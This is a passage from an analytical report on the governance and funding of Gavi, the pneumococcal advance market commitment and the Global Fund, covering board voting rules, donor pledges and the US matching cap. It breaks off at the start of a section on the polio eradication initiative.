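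Congress had approved $600 million for Gavi for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, but the administration withheld it. In May 2026 Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, said that Gavi was moving away from vaccines containing thimerosal. On 29 July the State Department announced that it would release the money immediately. It said it decided this after Gavi committed to "work towards transitioning mercury-containing vaccines" and to expand access to alternatives. Further American support will depend on Gavi's performance and reforms. Teknisk Ukeblad's *USA frigir midler til vaksinealliansen Gavi umiddelbart* reports that the State Department also refuses to let Gavi pass American money on to WHO.

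The restriction on WHO may have little effect, since Gavi can pay WHO from other donors' contributions. The commitment on thimerosal is vague but may matter more, because it concerns what Gavi buys with all donors' money. The United States obtained that commitment while it had no vote on the board. In June Gavi still expected its board to decide how to spend the $600 million, with malaria vaccines a likely priority, according to Pakistan Today's *Gavi eyes restored US funding for malaria vaccines* (2026). The board kept the formal power to allocate the money, but the United States had already influenced the choice of vaccines while withholding that money.

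The State Department said in July that it expected to resume its place on the board. But other donors already anchor all five seats for 2026, so they would have to rearrange their clusters to make room, and the board would have to approve the new member.

### The Gates Foundation's permanent seat

The Gates Foundation can keep its seat without making a pledge. Under the operating procedures, it gives up the seat only if it sends notice or goes more than a year without putting forward a representative. The board can dismiss the foundation's representative by a three-quarters vote, but the foundation may then choose another. To abolish the seat against the foundation's wishes, the board would have to amend the statutes. Without a consensus, that takes the votes of two-thirds of all board members, with absent members counted in the total, and Gavi must also submit the change to its Swiss regulator.

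Wellcome has similar protection at UK Biobank, but Gavi's board has both permanent and conditional seats. The Gates Foundation could stop its grants and still vote on how other funders' money is spent, while a government that had contributed for decades lost its seat after missing one round of pledges.

There are reasons to treat governments and the foundation differently. Many governments must share five seats, and allotting those seats by pledge gives each government a reason to keep paying. A permanent seat lets the foundation oppose a popular proposal without worrying that other donors will take its place. But this reasoning would support a permanent seat for any large, reliable funder, and it does not explain why the foundation should keep its seat if it stops being one.

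### A smaller budget

Gavi raises most of its money through a *replenishment*, a periodic campaign in which funders pledge money for the next few years. At its June 2025 pledging event it sought $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030, but by December it had raised $9.5 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF*. Five more years of American contributions at the old rate would have added about $1.5 billion, so the United States was the main cause of the $2.4 billion gap, though other rich countries had also cut their support.

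The board planned to spend $10 billion over the five years, compared with a forecast of $13.5 billion for the previous five. Donors had so far signed contracts for $2.9 billion of the new money. Before Gavi commits money to programmes for the first year, it must set aside enough to cover that year and the next two, which it estimated would require $5.5 billion. This rule makes Gavi slower to spend, but gives countries some protection if a donor fails to honour a pledge.

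Gavi cut its staff by 32%, from 643 to 440. It also decided to cut its funding for WHO and UNICEF by about 30%. Their permanent seats on the board did little to protect their budgets. UNICEF's representative withdrew from the vote on one part of the partner budget because of a conflict of interest. Other board members warned that cuts to partners could weaken the technical help countries rely on to run vaccination programmes. Gavi is also discussing how to work more closely with the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

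In July 2026 the board nevertheless kept its targets of reaching 500 million children and preventing 8–9 million deaths by 2030, according to Gavi (2026). Gavi counts as durable because it has outlasted its first five-year grant, changed leaders and kept working while its American funding was frozen. That record doesn't show whether it can meet the same targets with less money.

### Did recipient governments gain real choice?

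The new plan also changes how Gavi divides its money. The old system of rolling applications favoured countries that applied quickly. From 2026 Gavi will put nearly 90% of its vaccine money into *country vaccine budgets*, which set out in advance what each country can expect over five years. Gavi says countries will have "full control" over how they prioritise their vaccination programmes.

That overstates the change, because the board has already decided much of what the budgets will buy. Its list of guaranteed vaccines includes those against measles, polio, rotavirus, yellow fever and human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. It also includes the pneumococcal vaccine, which donors had earlier subsidised through an advance market commitment. Countries can choose how to spend only the remaining money.

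Gavi divides the discretionary money by a formula that favours countries with high death rates among children under five and low national income per person. The poorest group of countries will receive at least enough to continue their existing programmes and to offer malaria vaccines in up to 70% of the areas where transmission is moderate or high. No country can receive more than it needs to introduce every vaccine it is eligible for. Gavi's staff can also lower a country's share if they think it could not introduce new vaccines quickly enough to use the money.

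Suppose a country has a budget of $100 million, of which $80 million goes to the guaranteed vaccines and $15 million to its malaria programme. The government may shrink the malaria programme to pay for another vaccine, but if it doesn't, only $5 million remains for anything new. How much choice a country has will therefore depend on how much it already spends on optional vaccines.

Some governments mainly have to choose what to cut. Countries that already offer malaria vaccines in more than 70% of these areas have until 2028 to reduce Gavi's share of the programme or find other money for it. Board members also warned that countries moving towards paying for their own vaccines might have to shrink or end some programmes.

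Recipient governments have gained a longer planning period and the right to rank optional vaccines, but they influence the total budget, the guaranteed list and the formula only through their five board seats. Many have asked for stronger representation on the board, more leadership posts on its committees and greater diversity among the independent members. Gavi's *Governance Committee Chair Report* (2026) left these requests to an outside evaluation of the board.

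### Gates and health systems

The Gates Foundation has one of the 27 votes on Gavi's board, but a large funder can also influence an organisation because people know what it values. Storeng (2014), in *The GAVI Alliance and the ‘Gates approach’ to health system strengthening*, studied this influence through ethnographic research on Gavi's support for health systems, which are the clinics, staff and supply networks that deliver vaccines and other care.

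Storeng found that people in global health disagreed about what strengthening a health system meant. Some thought it included changing social and political conditions. Gavi's support came to represent what Storeng calls the "Gates approach", which favours targeted technical solutions with clear, measurable results. A fund can count the vaccine refrigerators it buys and the children it reaches, but the effect of better management in a district health office is much harder to measure. A funder that insists on measurable results is therefore likely to neglect such work.

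Development Today's *Critique of Gavi and Gates Foundation* (2015) reported that critics accused the two organisations of diverting attention and money from building up health systems in poor countries.

Gavi's spending is the best evidence against that charge. It disbursed $200 million for health systems in 2007 and 2008, when this support was new, and its board approved $1.3 billion for 2016 to 2020, according to the Center for Global Development. In 2010 the board also backed a joint funding platform for health systems with the Global Fund and the World Bank. If the Gates Foundation ever opposed all such spending, it evidently did not get its way.

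These sums are weaker evidence against Storeng's argument, which concerns the kind of work Gavi paid for. Gavi (2010) described the joint platform as "performance and results-based", which fits the Gates approach well. A 2016 review of country evaluations, summarised by the Center for Global Development, recommended that Gavi reconsider the scope and objectives of its health-system grants and give countries clearer information about them. This suggests that the confusion Storeng described had persisted.

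It is harder to show that the foundation caused Gavi's narrow approach. Gavi's statutes allow it to strengthen health systems only in support of its vaccine work, and government donors may also prefer results they can easily report to taxpayers. According to the Centre for Public Impact, one of Gavi's first objectives was to make immunisation coverage part of how health systems are designed and assessed. But Gavi adopted that objective when the foundation was providing its start-up money, so the foundation may have influenced Gavi from the start.

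The board's votes are unlikely to settle the question, because members try to reach consensus and staff may never propose anything they expect a major funder to reject. Better evidence would come from early drafts of Gavi's health-system policies, or from a major decision that the board made despite the foundation's open opposition.

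## The advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccine

In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation launched the first advance market commitment (AMC), promising $1.5 billion to subsidise purchases of vaccines against pneumococcus. The bacterium was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. The contributors never chose a company or a research project, and had little control over the programme after signing. Poor countries got the vaccine unusually quickly, but it is hard to tell how much the AMC contributed to that, because the first vaccines were almost ready when the AMC began.

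### Why companies build too little

A vaccine company has to pay for research and a factory before it can sell a dose. Once it has spent that money, it gains by selling at any price above production cost, so a large buyer such as an aid agency can bargain the price down towards that cost. Companies foresee this and invest less, which economists call a hold-up problem. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) built the first formal model of an advance market commitment (AMC), based on this problem. All three had served on the expert group that helped design the pneumococcal AMC.

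The figures in this example are invented, but the reasoning follows their model. Each dose costs $1 to make, and the factory capacity costs another $2, so the full cost is $3. Donors would vaccinate the children at greatest risk first, so the first doses each year are worth almost $11 each to them, and the value falls by $1 with every 25 million doses. If the donors owned the factory, they would build it to make 200 million doses a year, because the last of those doses is worth exactly $3.

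An independent company has to bargain with the donors after it has built the factory. If the two sides are equally strong, each gets half the difference between what a dose is worth and the $1 it costs to make. On a dose worth $4, the company would get $1.50 towards capacity that costs it $2, so it doesn't build that capacity, even though the dose is worth more than its full cost of $3. It builds only for doses worth at least $5, or 150 million a year. If the donors are strong enough to keep three-quarters of the difference, the company builds only for doses worth at least $9, or 50 million a year, which is 150 million fewer than if the donors had no bargaining strength.

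A subsidy can fix this. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining strength and donors add $2 a dose from money they have already committed for the purpose. The gain from a dose worth $3 rises from $2 to $4, and the company's half now covers the cost of capacity, so it builds enough for all 200 million doses.

The way donors pay the subsidy also matters. In the model, a fund that adds a fixed amount to the price of each dose until the money runs out gives a monopolist no extra reason to build capacity. Ignoring interest, a company with no competitors would empty a $1.5 billion fund that adds $3.50 per dose in about nine years by selling 50 million doses a year, or in about four by selling 100 million. It collects the whole fund either way, and if the unspent money earns interest, it loses nothing by waiting. Strong competition would encourage companies to build more, but only two could supply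 pneumococcal vaccine at first.

The expert group therefore recommended tying each company's share of the fund to the supply it promised. With a target of 200 million doses a year, a company that promised 50 million would earn $375 million, and one that promised 100 million would earn $750 million.

### The 2009 terms

The six contributors pledged the money in February 2007. Their joint statement, Gavi's *An Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2008), lists the amounts.

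| Contributor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | $635m | 42.3% |
| United Kingdom | $485m | 32.3% |
| Canada | $200m | 13.3% |
| Russia | $80m | 5.3% |
| Norway | $50m | 3.3% |
| Gates Foundation | $50m | 3.3% |

The legal agreement dates from 12 June 2009. The restated version, in Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011), limits the total subsidy to $1.5 billion and the annual supply to 200 million doses. Each company had to promise at least 10 million doses a year for at least ten years, and could take up to five years to build the capacity.

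Companies could charge a base price of no more than $3.50 a dose, according to Gavi's *Master Definitions Schedule* (2009). Gavi and the recipient countries shared this cost. The subsidy could raise the total to $7 a dose until a company had used up its share of the fund. The company then had to keep supplying the vaccine at the base price. An independent committee could raise the $3.50 ceiling in line with inflation, or by more if a company documented higher costs. In industrialised countries, the existing vaccine sold for more than $70 a dose, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *First Advance Market Commitment (AMC) pilot project formally launched* (2009).

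To qualify, a vaccine had to meet a target product profile. The main requirements were these:

- It had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of invasive disease in the target region, including types 1, 5 and 14, the most common in Gavi's countries.
- It had to work in children under two, with no more than three doses in the first year of life and the first at six weeks or earlier.
- It had to last at least 24 months in an ordinary vaccine refrigerator.
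- It had to be about as safe as the existing vaccine, or safer, and pass WHO's quality review.

A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That was enough to add $3.50 to the price of about 64 million doses. Over ten years the company would supply 300 million doses, receiving $7 each for roughly the first fifth and $3.50 each for the rest, an average of $4.25. GSK and Pfizer became the first suppliers in March 2010, and each promised 30 million doses a year, according to BioPharm International's *GSK and Pfizer Provide Vaccines to Third World Countries through GAVI Alliance*.

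The subsidy was the smaller part of the cost. Buying 200 million doses a year for ten years at the full base price would cost $7 billion, mostly from Gavi's ordinary budget. Gavi's board had to approve a budget for each supply contract, so the companies still depended on Gavi's future fundraising for most of this income.

### Who held the money and judged the vaccines

The World Bank collected the contributions and held them on its own balance sheet. Each contributor had signed a binding grant agreement, so a new government could not simply drop the payments from its next budget, as it could with an ordinary aid pledge. Gavi forecast demand, and UNICEF invited offers and signed contracts with the companies, according to Gavi's *How it works*.

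The independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the specification, and nobody could appeal. A panel drawn from Gavi, the World Bank, WHO and two associations of vaccine manufacturers appointed its members. None of the six contributors had a seat on that panel. The committee could relax the specification if no company was able to meet it in time, but could never make it stricter. This protected companies from a buyer demanding more after they had invested.

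The contributors could not steer the research, because they awarded no grants and approved no research plans. Each company decided how to develop and make its vaccine. The contributors made their main choices before signing, when they picked the disease and accepted the price and the specification. Afterwards, Gavi and the World Bank had to consult them before changing the offer, and needed written consent from all six to alter the standard agreement with manufacturers. Any contributor could therefore block a change to that agreement, but none could impose one.

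Donor governments and the Gates Foundation kept some indirect influence through their votes on Gavi's board. Gavi and the World Bank could together suspend payments to a company, but only for reasons set out in the agreement, such as the loss of a licence, insolvency or a serious breach of contract. They could also suspend payments if they found the AMC was irreversibly failing to meet its objectives, a criterion that left more room for judgement.

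### How quickly the vaccine reached children

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that by 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and they received more than 160 million doses a year. To estimate the AMC's effect, the paper compares how long coverage in Gavi's countries took to catch up with coverage worldwide for the pneumococcal vaccine and for the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea in children. Gavi bought both vaccines over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an AMC.

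The pneumococcal vaccine caught up almost five years faster than the rotavirus vaccine, and its shortages were less severe. If it had spread as slowly, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

A comparison with a single vaccine can't establish that the AMC caused the difference, because countries may have wanted one vaccine more or found it easier to introduce. The measure also favors a vaccine that spreads slowly in the rest of the world, because Gavi's countries then have less catching up to do. *Unjournal evals*, a set of notes on the paper, fairly describes the estimates as "spreadsheet empirics". The economists did explain why they chose rotavirus over the other vaccines that countries were introducing with Gavi's support. Three were old products, rich countries made little use of the yellow fever vaccine,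 and the human papillomavirus vaccine goes to older children.

The most quoted result is that the vaccine had saved an estimated 700,000 lives by 2020. That figure measures the effect of the vaccine, not of the AMC. Kremer and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the AMC, or at what price. The figure is also lower than supporters had hoped. Gavi's *Pilot AMC for pneumococcal disease* put the potential at 900,000 lives saved by 2015 and more than 7 million by 2030.

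The economists argue that the AMC was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped up adoption, because the vaccine is so cost-effective. About $1.24 billion of the fund was committed by early 2020. By a rough calculation, if the AMC caused only a tenth of the difference from rotavirus, it cost about $1,100 per year of healthy life, including the price of the extra doses. That is below the economists' threshold for a highly cost-effective programme, which is $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi's countries in 2009. But for the AMC to match a programme that buys a year of healthy life for $150, it would have to have caused essentially the whole difference. The calculation leaves out any benefit after 2018, so it somewhat understates the AMC's value.

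In 2013, an evaluation for Gavi found that the commitment's design had contributed "at least in part" to greater supply and uptake, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI Report* (2013).

### Prices and a third supplier

By early 2020, GSK and Pfizer had lowered their base price to $2.90 a dose, while lower-income countries in the Americas paid at least $12 and the main US public health agency paid $137.

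The Serum Institute of India became the third supplier. Its vaccine passed WHO's review in December 2019, and Gavi awarded Serum $75 million of the $262 million left in the fund, according to The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020). By the fund's formula, that share corresponds to 10 million doses a year. Serum offered its vaccine to poor countries for about $2 a dose. Holding back part of the fund for later suppliers may have encouraged Serum to enter the market, but it had also received substantial push funding, so its entry cannot be attributed to the AMC alone.

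Nine low- and middle-income countries were using a $2 vaccine by April 2026, according to Stop Pneumonia's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026). Worldwide, 67% of one-year-olds had received all three doses of pneumococcal vaccine in 2024. Coverage in the 57 countries that Gavi now tracks rose from 56% in 2019 to 75% in 2024, mostly because India finished introducing the vaccine, which it had begun doing in only five states in 2017. The economists had suggested that an Indian supplier might persuade India to expand its use of the vaccine. The expansion is consistent with that suggestion, though India may have had other reasons.

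### Did donors pay too much for vaccines that were nearly finished?

In its critique, the MSF Access Campaign (2020) points out that the first of the AMC's four objectives was to speed up research and development. But in 2007 a vaccine for rich countries already existed, and vaccines covering the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials, so the AMC can't have prompted most of the research behind GSK's and Pfizer's products.

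The economists largely accept this, but reply that an AMC serves a different purpose for a near technology than for a distant one. When a vaccine is nearly finished, the hard part is getting companies to build enough capacity to supply poor countries, which the 2009 terms rewarded. If nobody has a vaccine yet, the subsidy must be large enough to pay for research as well, and the specification is harder to write because nobody can foresee every way a vaccine might meet it and still be of little use. Requiring countries to pay a small part of the price then becomes an important safeguard, because they can refuse to buy a disappointing vaccine, in which case the donors pay nothing.

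Donors who reserve money for a second and third company help keep later prices down, but they also reduce the reward for being first. This approach suits a technology that is nearly ready better than one that is still far off, for which donors most need someone to succeed.

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 mainly for distant targets such as a malaria vaccine, and Kremer and his co-authors still think AMCs for such targets might bring larger benefits. They suspect that politics favours near targets, because companies with a product almost ready have more reason to lobby and politicians prefer a success that arrives while they are in office.

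MSF's other objection is that the donors overpaid. In *262 million subsidy should not go to pharma giants Pfizer and GSK*, it argued that both companies had already been "generously rewarded" and that donors should save the remaining money for a cheaper vaccine. It also said the companies' prices were the reason about a quarter of the world's countries had not introduced the vaccine. Many countries had incomes too high to qualify for the AMC price but could not afford what the companies charged elsewhere.

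Kremer and colleagues reply that the cost of making a dose is the wrong benchmark. Donors had to offer enough for companies to take part, and companies also had to consider the cost of new capacity and the risk that richer countries would demand the same low price. Donors did not know the lowest offer companies would accept. Overpaying would waste some money, but offering too little would be much worse because children would go without the vaccine.

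The case for a generous price is much weaker for donors with very good alternative uses for their money. The economists calculate that donors who could otherwise buy a year of healthy life for $1,638 should have offered $2 instead of $3.50 only if the risk of the companies refusing was below 1.5%. Donors who could otherwise buy one for $150 could have accepted a risk of up to 25%.

The economists concede that at least one company would probably have accepted a lower price, since both continued to supply at $2.90. But under their own model this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the companies had already built much of their capacity by the time the price fell, and a company that has already built will accept a price that would not have persuaded it to build. The donors probably overpaid, but the later prices can't be used to work out by how much.

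### Later commitments and the 2026 proposal

In 2020 Gavi set up an AMC for COVID-19 vaccines as part of COVAX. According to Gavi's *COVAX AMC Stakeholders Group Terms of Reference*, the founding contributors could transfer their surplus from the pneumococcal fund to the new AMC. Gavi also uses pull funding to encourage vaccine manufacturing in Africa. Under its *Amended AVMA key terms* (2025), manufacturers can earn milestone payments of $10 million to $25 million, plus a subsidy on each dose. Outside health, a group of buyers called Frontier, led by the payments company Stripe, has committed $1.8 billion to buying permanent carbon removal.

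Still, only a handful of AMCs have followed the first. The Center for Global Development, a think tank whose working group helped turn the original idea into a practical plan, says this is because AMCs are expensive, they take a long time to design and few institutions can run them. In 2026 it proposed that people who have made fortunes from AI pay for more of them. It expects the AI boom to produce between $37 billion and $100 billion of charitable spending a year over the next few years.

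Under the proposal, donors would fund a set of pull mechanisms worth $10–12 billion, which the Market Shaping Accelerator, a group run by the proposal's author, has already designed. They would also help create a permanent "AMC bank" to write standard contracts, hold money, arrange independent checks and make payments. The World Bank did some of this for the pneumococcal AMC, but many pull mechanisms are too small to justify their own trust fund or fall outside a development bank's mandate.

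About four-fifths of the $10–12 billion would go to two projects, a set of antiviral drugs that work against many viruses ($3.5 billion) and a COVID-19 vaccine that works against every variant ($4.7–6.4 billion). In August 2026 only two of the mechanisms were live and raising money, one for a test for infections in newborns and one for a sensor for unsafe drinking water. Together they need about $72 million.

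The Center for Global Development cites the pneumococcal AMC as evidence that pull funding works, but the pneumococcal vaccine was close to completion, while the two largest projects are for technologies that are still far off. The pilot showed that companies will sign long supply contracts for a product they have almost finished. It did not test whether a promised subsidy can get a company to start research that may take a decade and still fail.

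The proposal also emphasises that donors pay nothing if nobody succeeds, but to make their promise to pay credible, they would have to lock up the money or bind themselves in some other way for years. This is especially important for donors whose wealth is in AI company shares, which could lose much of their value before anyone has a drug to sell.

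## The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria

The Global Fund pays for treatment and prevention of three diseases in more than 130 countries. Like Gavi, it is a pooled fund, and governments provide almost nine-tenths of its money. The United States, the largest funder, has one of the 20 votes on its board. Recipient governments and civil society hold half the votes, and four of their ten members can block a contested decision.

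### A fund without country offices

The fund began in 2002 as a way to send large sums to poor countries without building another aid agency. It has no country offices. A national committee of officials, charities and people living with the diseases draws up each country's application. The Technical Review Panel, a group of independent experts appointed by the board, judges the applications and makes recommendations, and the board approves the funding. The World Bank holds the money in trust, and outside firms in each country check how recipients spend it.

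Donors therefore help to set the rules but do not pick the projects. This system has kept the staff small, according to doc.surf's online encyclopedia entry *The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria*. It also creates a conflict of interest, because members of a national committee may receive some of the money they apply for. Because the fund has no staff of its own in recipient countries, it relies on others to notice when money goes missing.

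### How four votes can stop a decision

The bylaws of the Global Fund (2022) divide the 20 voting members into two groups of ten.

| Donor group | Votes | Implementer group | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 8 | Recipient governments | 7 |
| Private foundations | 1 | Charities from developing countries | 1 |
| Companies | 1 | Charities from richer countries | 1 |
| | | People living with or affected by the diseases | 1 |

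WHO and the World Bank, which vote at Gavi, have seats here but no votes.

The board first tries to reach consensus. If it fails, a motion needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present in each group. When everyone attends, that means seven votes in each group, so four members of one group can defeat a motion that the other 16 board members support. Six members of a group are enough to hold a meeting, and when only six, seven or eight are present, three can block a motion. Because the rule counts members present rather than votes cast, abstaining has the same effect as voting against. On Gavi's board, by comparison, blocking a decision takes ten of 27 votes.

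Recipient governments can block a decision by themselves, unlike at Gavi. The three civil society members need one government to join them to do so if the whole group is present. This double majority is an old rule, since the Global Fund's *Board Decisions* records it in an amendment that gave donor governments their eighth seat.

The Gates Foundation has pledged $912 million for the next round of grants, about 7% of the total pledged so far. That brings its contributions since 2002 to nearly $5 billion, according to the Global Fund (2025). The seat for private foundations carries 5% of the votes, so even if Gates always fills it, its formal power is roughly in line with its share of the money. Unlike Gavi's rules, the Global Fund's do not reserve the seat for Gates by name. The foundations' representative would need three allies to block a motion with the whole donor group present.

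The board can also pass a motion without a vote by inviting objections. Four objections from one group stop the motion, but if it is a motion to refuse funding, stopping it takes four from each group. Four donors can therefore hold up a grant, while recipients cannot block a refusal without help from donors.

Neither the donors nor the implementers have a guaranteed veto over the choice of executive director. According to a Global Fund paper on voting procedures (2026), the final candidate normally needs the votes of two-thirds of each group. If the vote deadlocks, the threshold falls in stages to a simple majority of the whole board. At that point, the ten donor members and one implementer could appoint someone whom the other nine implementers opposed.

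In October 2026 the board chose Mark Dybul, an American who had led the fund from 2013 to 2017, as executive director. His four-year term starts in early 2027. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director*, cites unnamed sources who say he has strong backing from the Trump administration. The ballot is secret, so it is hard to tell how much this backing mattered.

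The United States does not always get the decisions it wants from the board. In February 2026 the board set aside $260 million for "catalytic investments", which are separate from the main country grants. The United States did not support this, according to sources cited by Djoko Kamgain (2026) in *Global Fund Board's 54th Meeting*. Aidspan's *54th Global Fund Board meeting* (2026), an editorial from an organisation that monitors the fund, still argues that American influence and shrinking aid are pushing the fund to withdraw from countries sooner.

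### The American cap

In 2003 Congress limited American contributions to 33% of what the fund receives from all sources, and it later renewed the limit. Each American dollar therefore requires about two from other donors. If the others give $6 billion, the United States can give up to about $3 billion, and it can give more only if they do.

DNDi's 25% limit on any one donor works similarly, but here the United States imposed the limit on itself. Like other forms of matching, the US cap gives other funders a reason to contribute, but it also means the fund loses more when they cut. When the United States is already at the limit, a $200 million cut by other funders costs the fund $300 million.

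The match works in only one direction, so if the United States gives less, the other donors can still give the same amount or more. The cap keeps the fund from relying on one government for most of its money, but a third is still too much to replace quickly.

### The crisis of 2011

In January 2011 the Associated Press reported that the fund's own inspector general had found fraud in grants to several countries. The fund was trying to recover $34 million, about a quarter of 1% of the $13 billion it had paid out by then. Losses may have been larger, because the inspector general had audited only some countries. Germany and Sweden were among the donors that held back payments.

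The donors were reasonably concerned, because a fund without country offices needs strong outside checks. But they also penalised the fund for looking for fraud and publishing what it found. An agency that investigated less would have had less to report and might have kept its funding.

At the time, countries applied for grants in numbered rounds. In November 2011 the board cancelled the eleventh round because it no longer expected enough money to pay for it. The fraud was only part of the reason, because the financial crisis had also strained donors' budgets. The board offered temporary funding to keep essential services running, but countries that had planned to expand their programmes had to wait.

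In January 2012 the executive director, Michel Kazatchkine, announced his resignation, and the Gates Foundation gave the fund a promissory note for $750 million. That was more than the $650 million the foundation had contributed in the previous ten years. The note, a signed promise to pay, gave the fund a firmer basis for planning grants than an ordinary pledge.

The fund was then paying out roughly $3 billion a year, so the note would have covered about three months. The note also publicly showed the confidence of a donor that could act without waiting for a legislature. Governments returned, and in December 2013 donors pledged $12 billion for the next three years. The note may have encouraged them, but the fund had also changed its management and tightened its financial controls, so it is impossible to say how much credit Gates deserves.

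### Cuts and a missed target in 2025–26

The fund's next crisis came when donors were slow to pay their pledges. In 2025 it cut about $1.4 billion from grants it had already agreed with recipients for the current three-year cycle. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 53rd Global Fund Board Meeting* describes the board's debate on these cuts. The delegation represents charities from poorer countries and holds one of the implementer group's ten votes.

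By the end of September 2025, donors had paid $11.43 billion, or 83% of their adjusted pledges from the previous replenishment, according to the Global Fund's *Resource Mobilization Eighth Replenishment Update*. Some had paid early to help. Gavi's rule of setting money aside in advance is meant to prevent this kind of cut.

The fund sought $18 billion in its eighth replenishment. Donor Tracker's *From pledges to impact* explains that this would only have maintained existing support, because money left over from the fund's COVID-19 programme had topped up the previous cycle. A summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 raised $11.34 billion, according to Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge*. By October 2026 the total was $12.64 billion, $5.36 billion short of the target.

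These were the main pledges:

| Donor | Pledge | Share of $12.64bn |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.60bn | 36% |
| Germany | €1bn (about $1.15bn) | 9% |
| United Kingdom | £850m ($1.11bn) | 9% |
| Gates Foundation | $912m | 7% |

The American, British and Gates figures come from the Global Fund's *Eighth Replenishment Pledges List*. The four donors account for about 62% of the total. If the Gates Foundation fills the private foundations' seat, the four donors have the four votes needed to block a decision when everyone is present.

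The American pledge was larger than many people had expected from a government that had just dismantled its own aid agency. But Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Raises $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6 Billion From United States* reports that the pledge carries the usual matching condition. At 36% of the total, it exceeds the limit set by that condition.

Paying the full American pledge of $4.6 billion would require $9.2 billion from other donors. If the $12.64 billion total includes the whole American pledge, other donors have promised $8.04 billion, enough to release only $4.02 billion. Releasing the remaining $580 million would require another $1.16 billion from other donors. This calculation covers only the eighth replenishment, so the amount at risk would change if the American government counted contributions over a longer period.

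Germany had given €1.4 billion in the previous round and cut its new pledge by about $460 million. Because the match is unmet, that cut also puts about $230 million of American money out of reach. The cap did not prevent Germany's cut, though Congress may have hoped it would keep other governments paying.

The board has approved $10.78 billion for country grants from 2027 to 2029, after which some countries will receive nothing. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026) reports that 61 disease programmes in 35 countries will get their last grants in this cycle, and another 21 are due to lose support by the end of the next. The delegation warned that some countries will not be ready, especially where the law criminalises people at high risk of infection. It joined several other delegations in asking the fund's staff to do much more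 to prepare them. The fund also has to close a $130 million gap in its own operating budget.

The Global Fund (2026) announced that its board had created a Malaria Impact Accelerator in late October to raise and spend additional restricted contributions. The accelerator may attract donors who would not have given to the general pool. But if they would have given the money anyway, earmarking it for malaria leaves the board less free to move funds to AIDS or tuberculosis.

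The fund counts as durable because it has outlasted its first grants and several changes of director, but many of the programmes it pays for are less secure. In both crises, it survived partly by making countries wait for money or accept less of it.

### Talks with Gavi

Gavi and the Global Fund raise money from many of the same governments, and their work increasingly overlaps. For instance, Gavi buys malaria vaccines, while the Global Fund buys mosquito nets and malaria drugs. A health ministry may have to prepare separate applications, on different timetables, for parts of a single malaria programme.

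A joint working group began to address this in September 2024. A committee of Gavi's board later concluded that the group lacked a sufficient mandate and clear decision-making. In June 2025 the two chief executives replaced it with a task force. That year they told Reuters, in a story republished by GDN Online, that they were discussing merging some functions.

By December 2025, Gavi's board and two Global Fund committees had steered the task force away from a full merger. A Global Fund update (2026) lists their reasons for preferring practical cooperation, including the risk of disruption and the need for realistic expectations about savings. Separate fundraising also keeps one failed campaign from reducing both budgets. In January, Gavi's chief executive, Sania Nishtar, did not rule out a full merger, saying that "anything is theoretically possible", according to Devex's *Gavi reforms put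 countries in the driver's seat*.

The task force considered a modest reform, letting countries submit joint malaria applications, but dropped the idea because the two funds' timetables did not fit. Instead, it agreed to give each country a single package of information about the available malaria funding. Staff had completed two of nine short-term projects by February 2026.

To merge, the two organizations would also have to agree on voting rules. Under the Global Fund's rules, recipient governments would gain a veto over vaccine decisions, which they do not have at Gavi. They would lose their veto over AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria grants under Gavi's rules, which would also give the Gates Foundation a permanent seat in its own name. The American cap might have to cover the combined budget too. Any of these changes would give someone with a vote a reason to object.

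In July 2026, Gavi's *Collaboration with the Global Fund* (2026) described the collaboration as moving into implementation. The Global Fund's board wanted to start with tuberculosis, so countries would be ready if a new vaccine arrived, and its staff proposed bringing a decision on the collaboration to the October meeting. Two days after his appointment, Dybul argued that the future of global health lay in countries' own health systems rather than mergers in Geneva (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Dismissing Geneva Mergers, Global Fund’s Dybul Wants To Focus On Country Capacity*). With Dybul taking over in early 2027, a full merger looks unlikely soon.

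The Developing Country NGO Delegation supports closer work on tuberculosis but opposes a broad reorganisation without an agreed direction. It would rather spend scarce money on services than on a long institutional change of uncertain value. Community representatives complained that the arrangements with Gavi did not give them a large enough role. They have more to lose than most from a merger, since civil society has three of the Global Fund's 20 votes but only one of Gavi's 27.

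The Global Fund's governance is also under review. In July, board members broadly agreed to keep the present model but cut low-value reports and hold more meetings online. Some also suggested smaller delegations, but others feared this would hurt the members with the least money and technical support. Several recipient countries want larger changes, and some have asked for a review of the board's composition to give more weight to the places where the three diseases do the most harm.

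## The Global Polio Eradication Initiative

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) is a coalition that vaccinates children against polio, a viral disease that can paralyse or kill them. Unlike Gavi and the Global Fund, which raise money for work with no fixed end, the GPEI plans to close once it has wiped out the virus. It began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, and has since cut annual cases from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. It has also repeatedly missed its deadlines, and a change of vaccine in 2016 led to outbreaks that paralysed thousands of children.

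### Six partners and a board

WHO, Rotary International, UNICEF and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started the programme. The Gates Foundation joined later, and Gavi became the sixth core partner in 2019.

| Partner | Main contribution |
|---|---|
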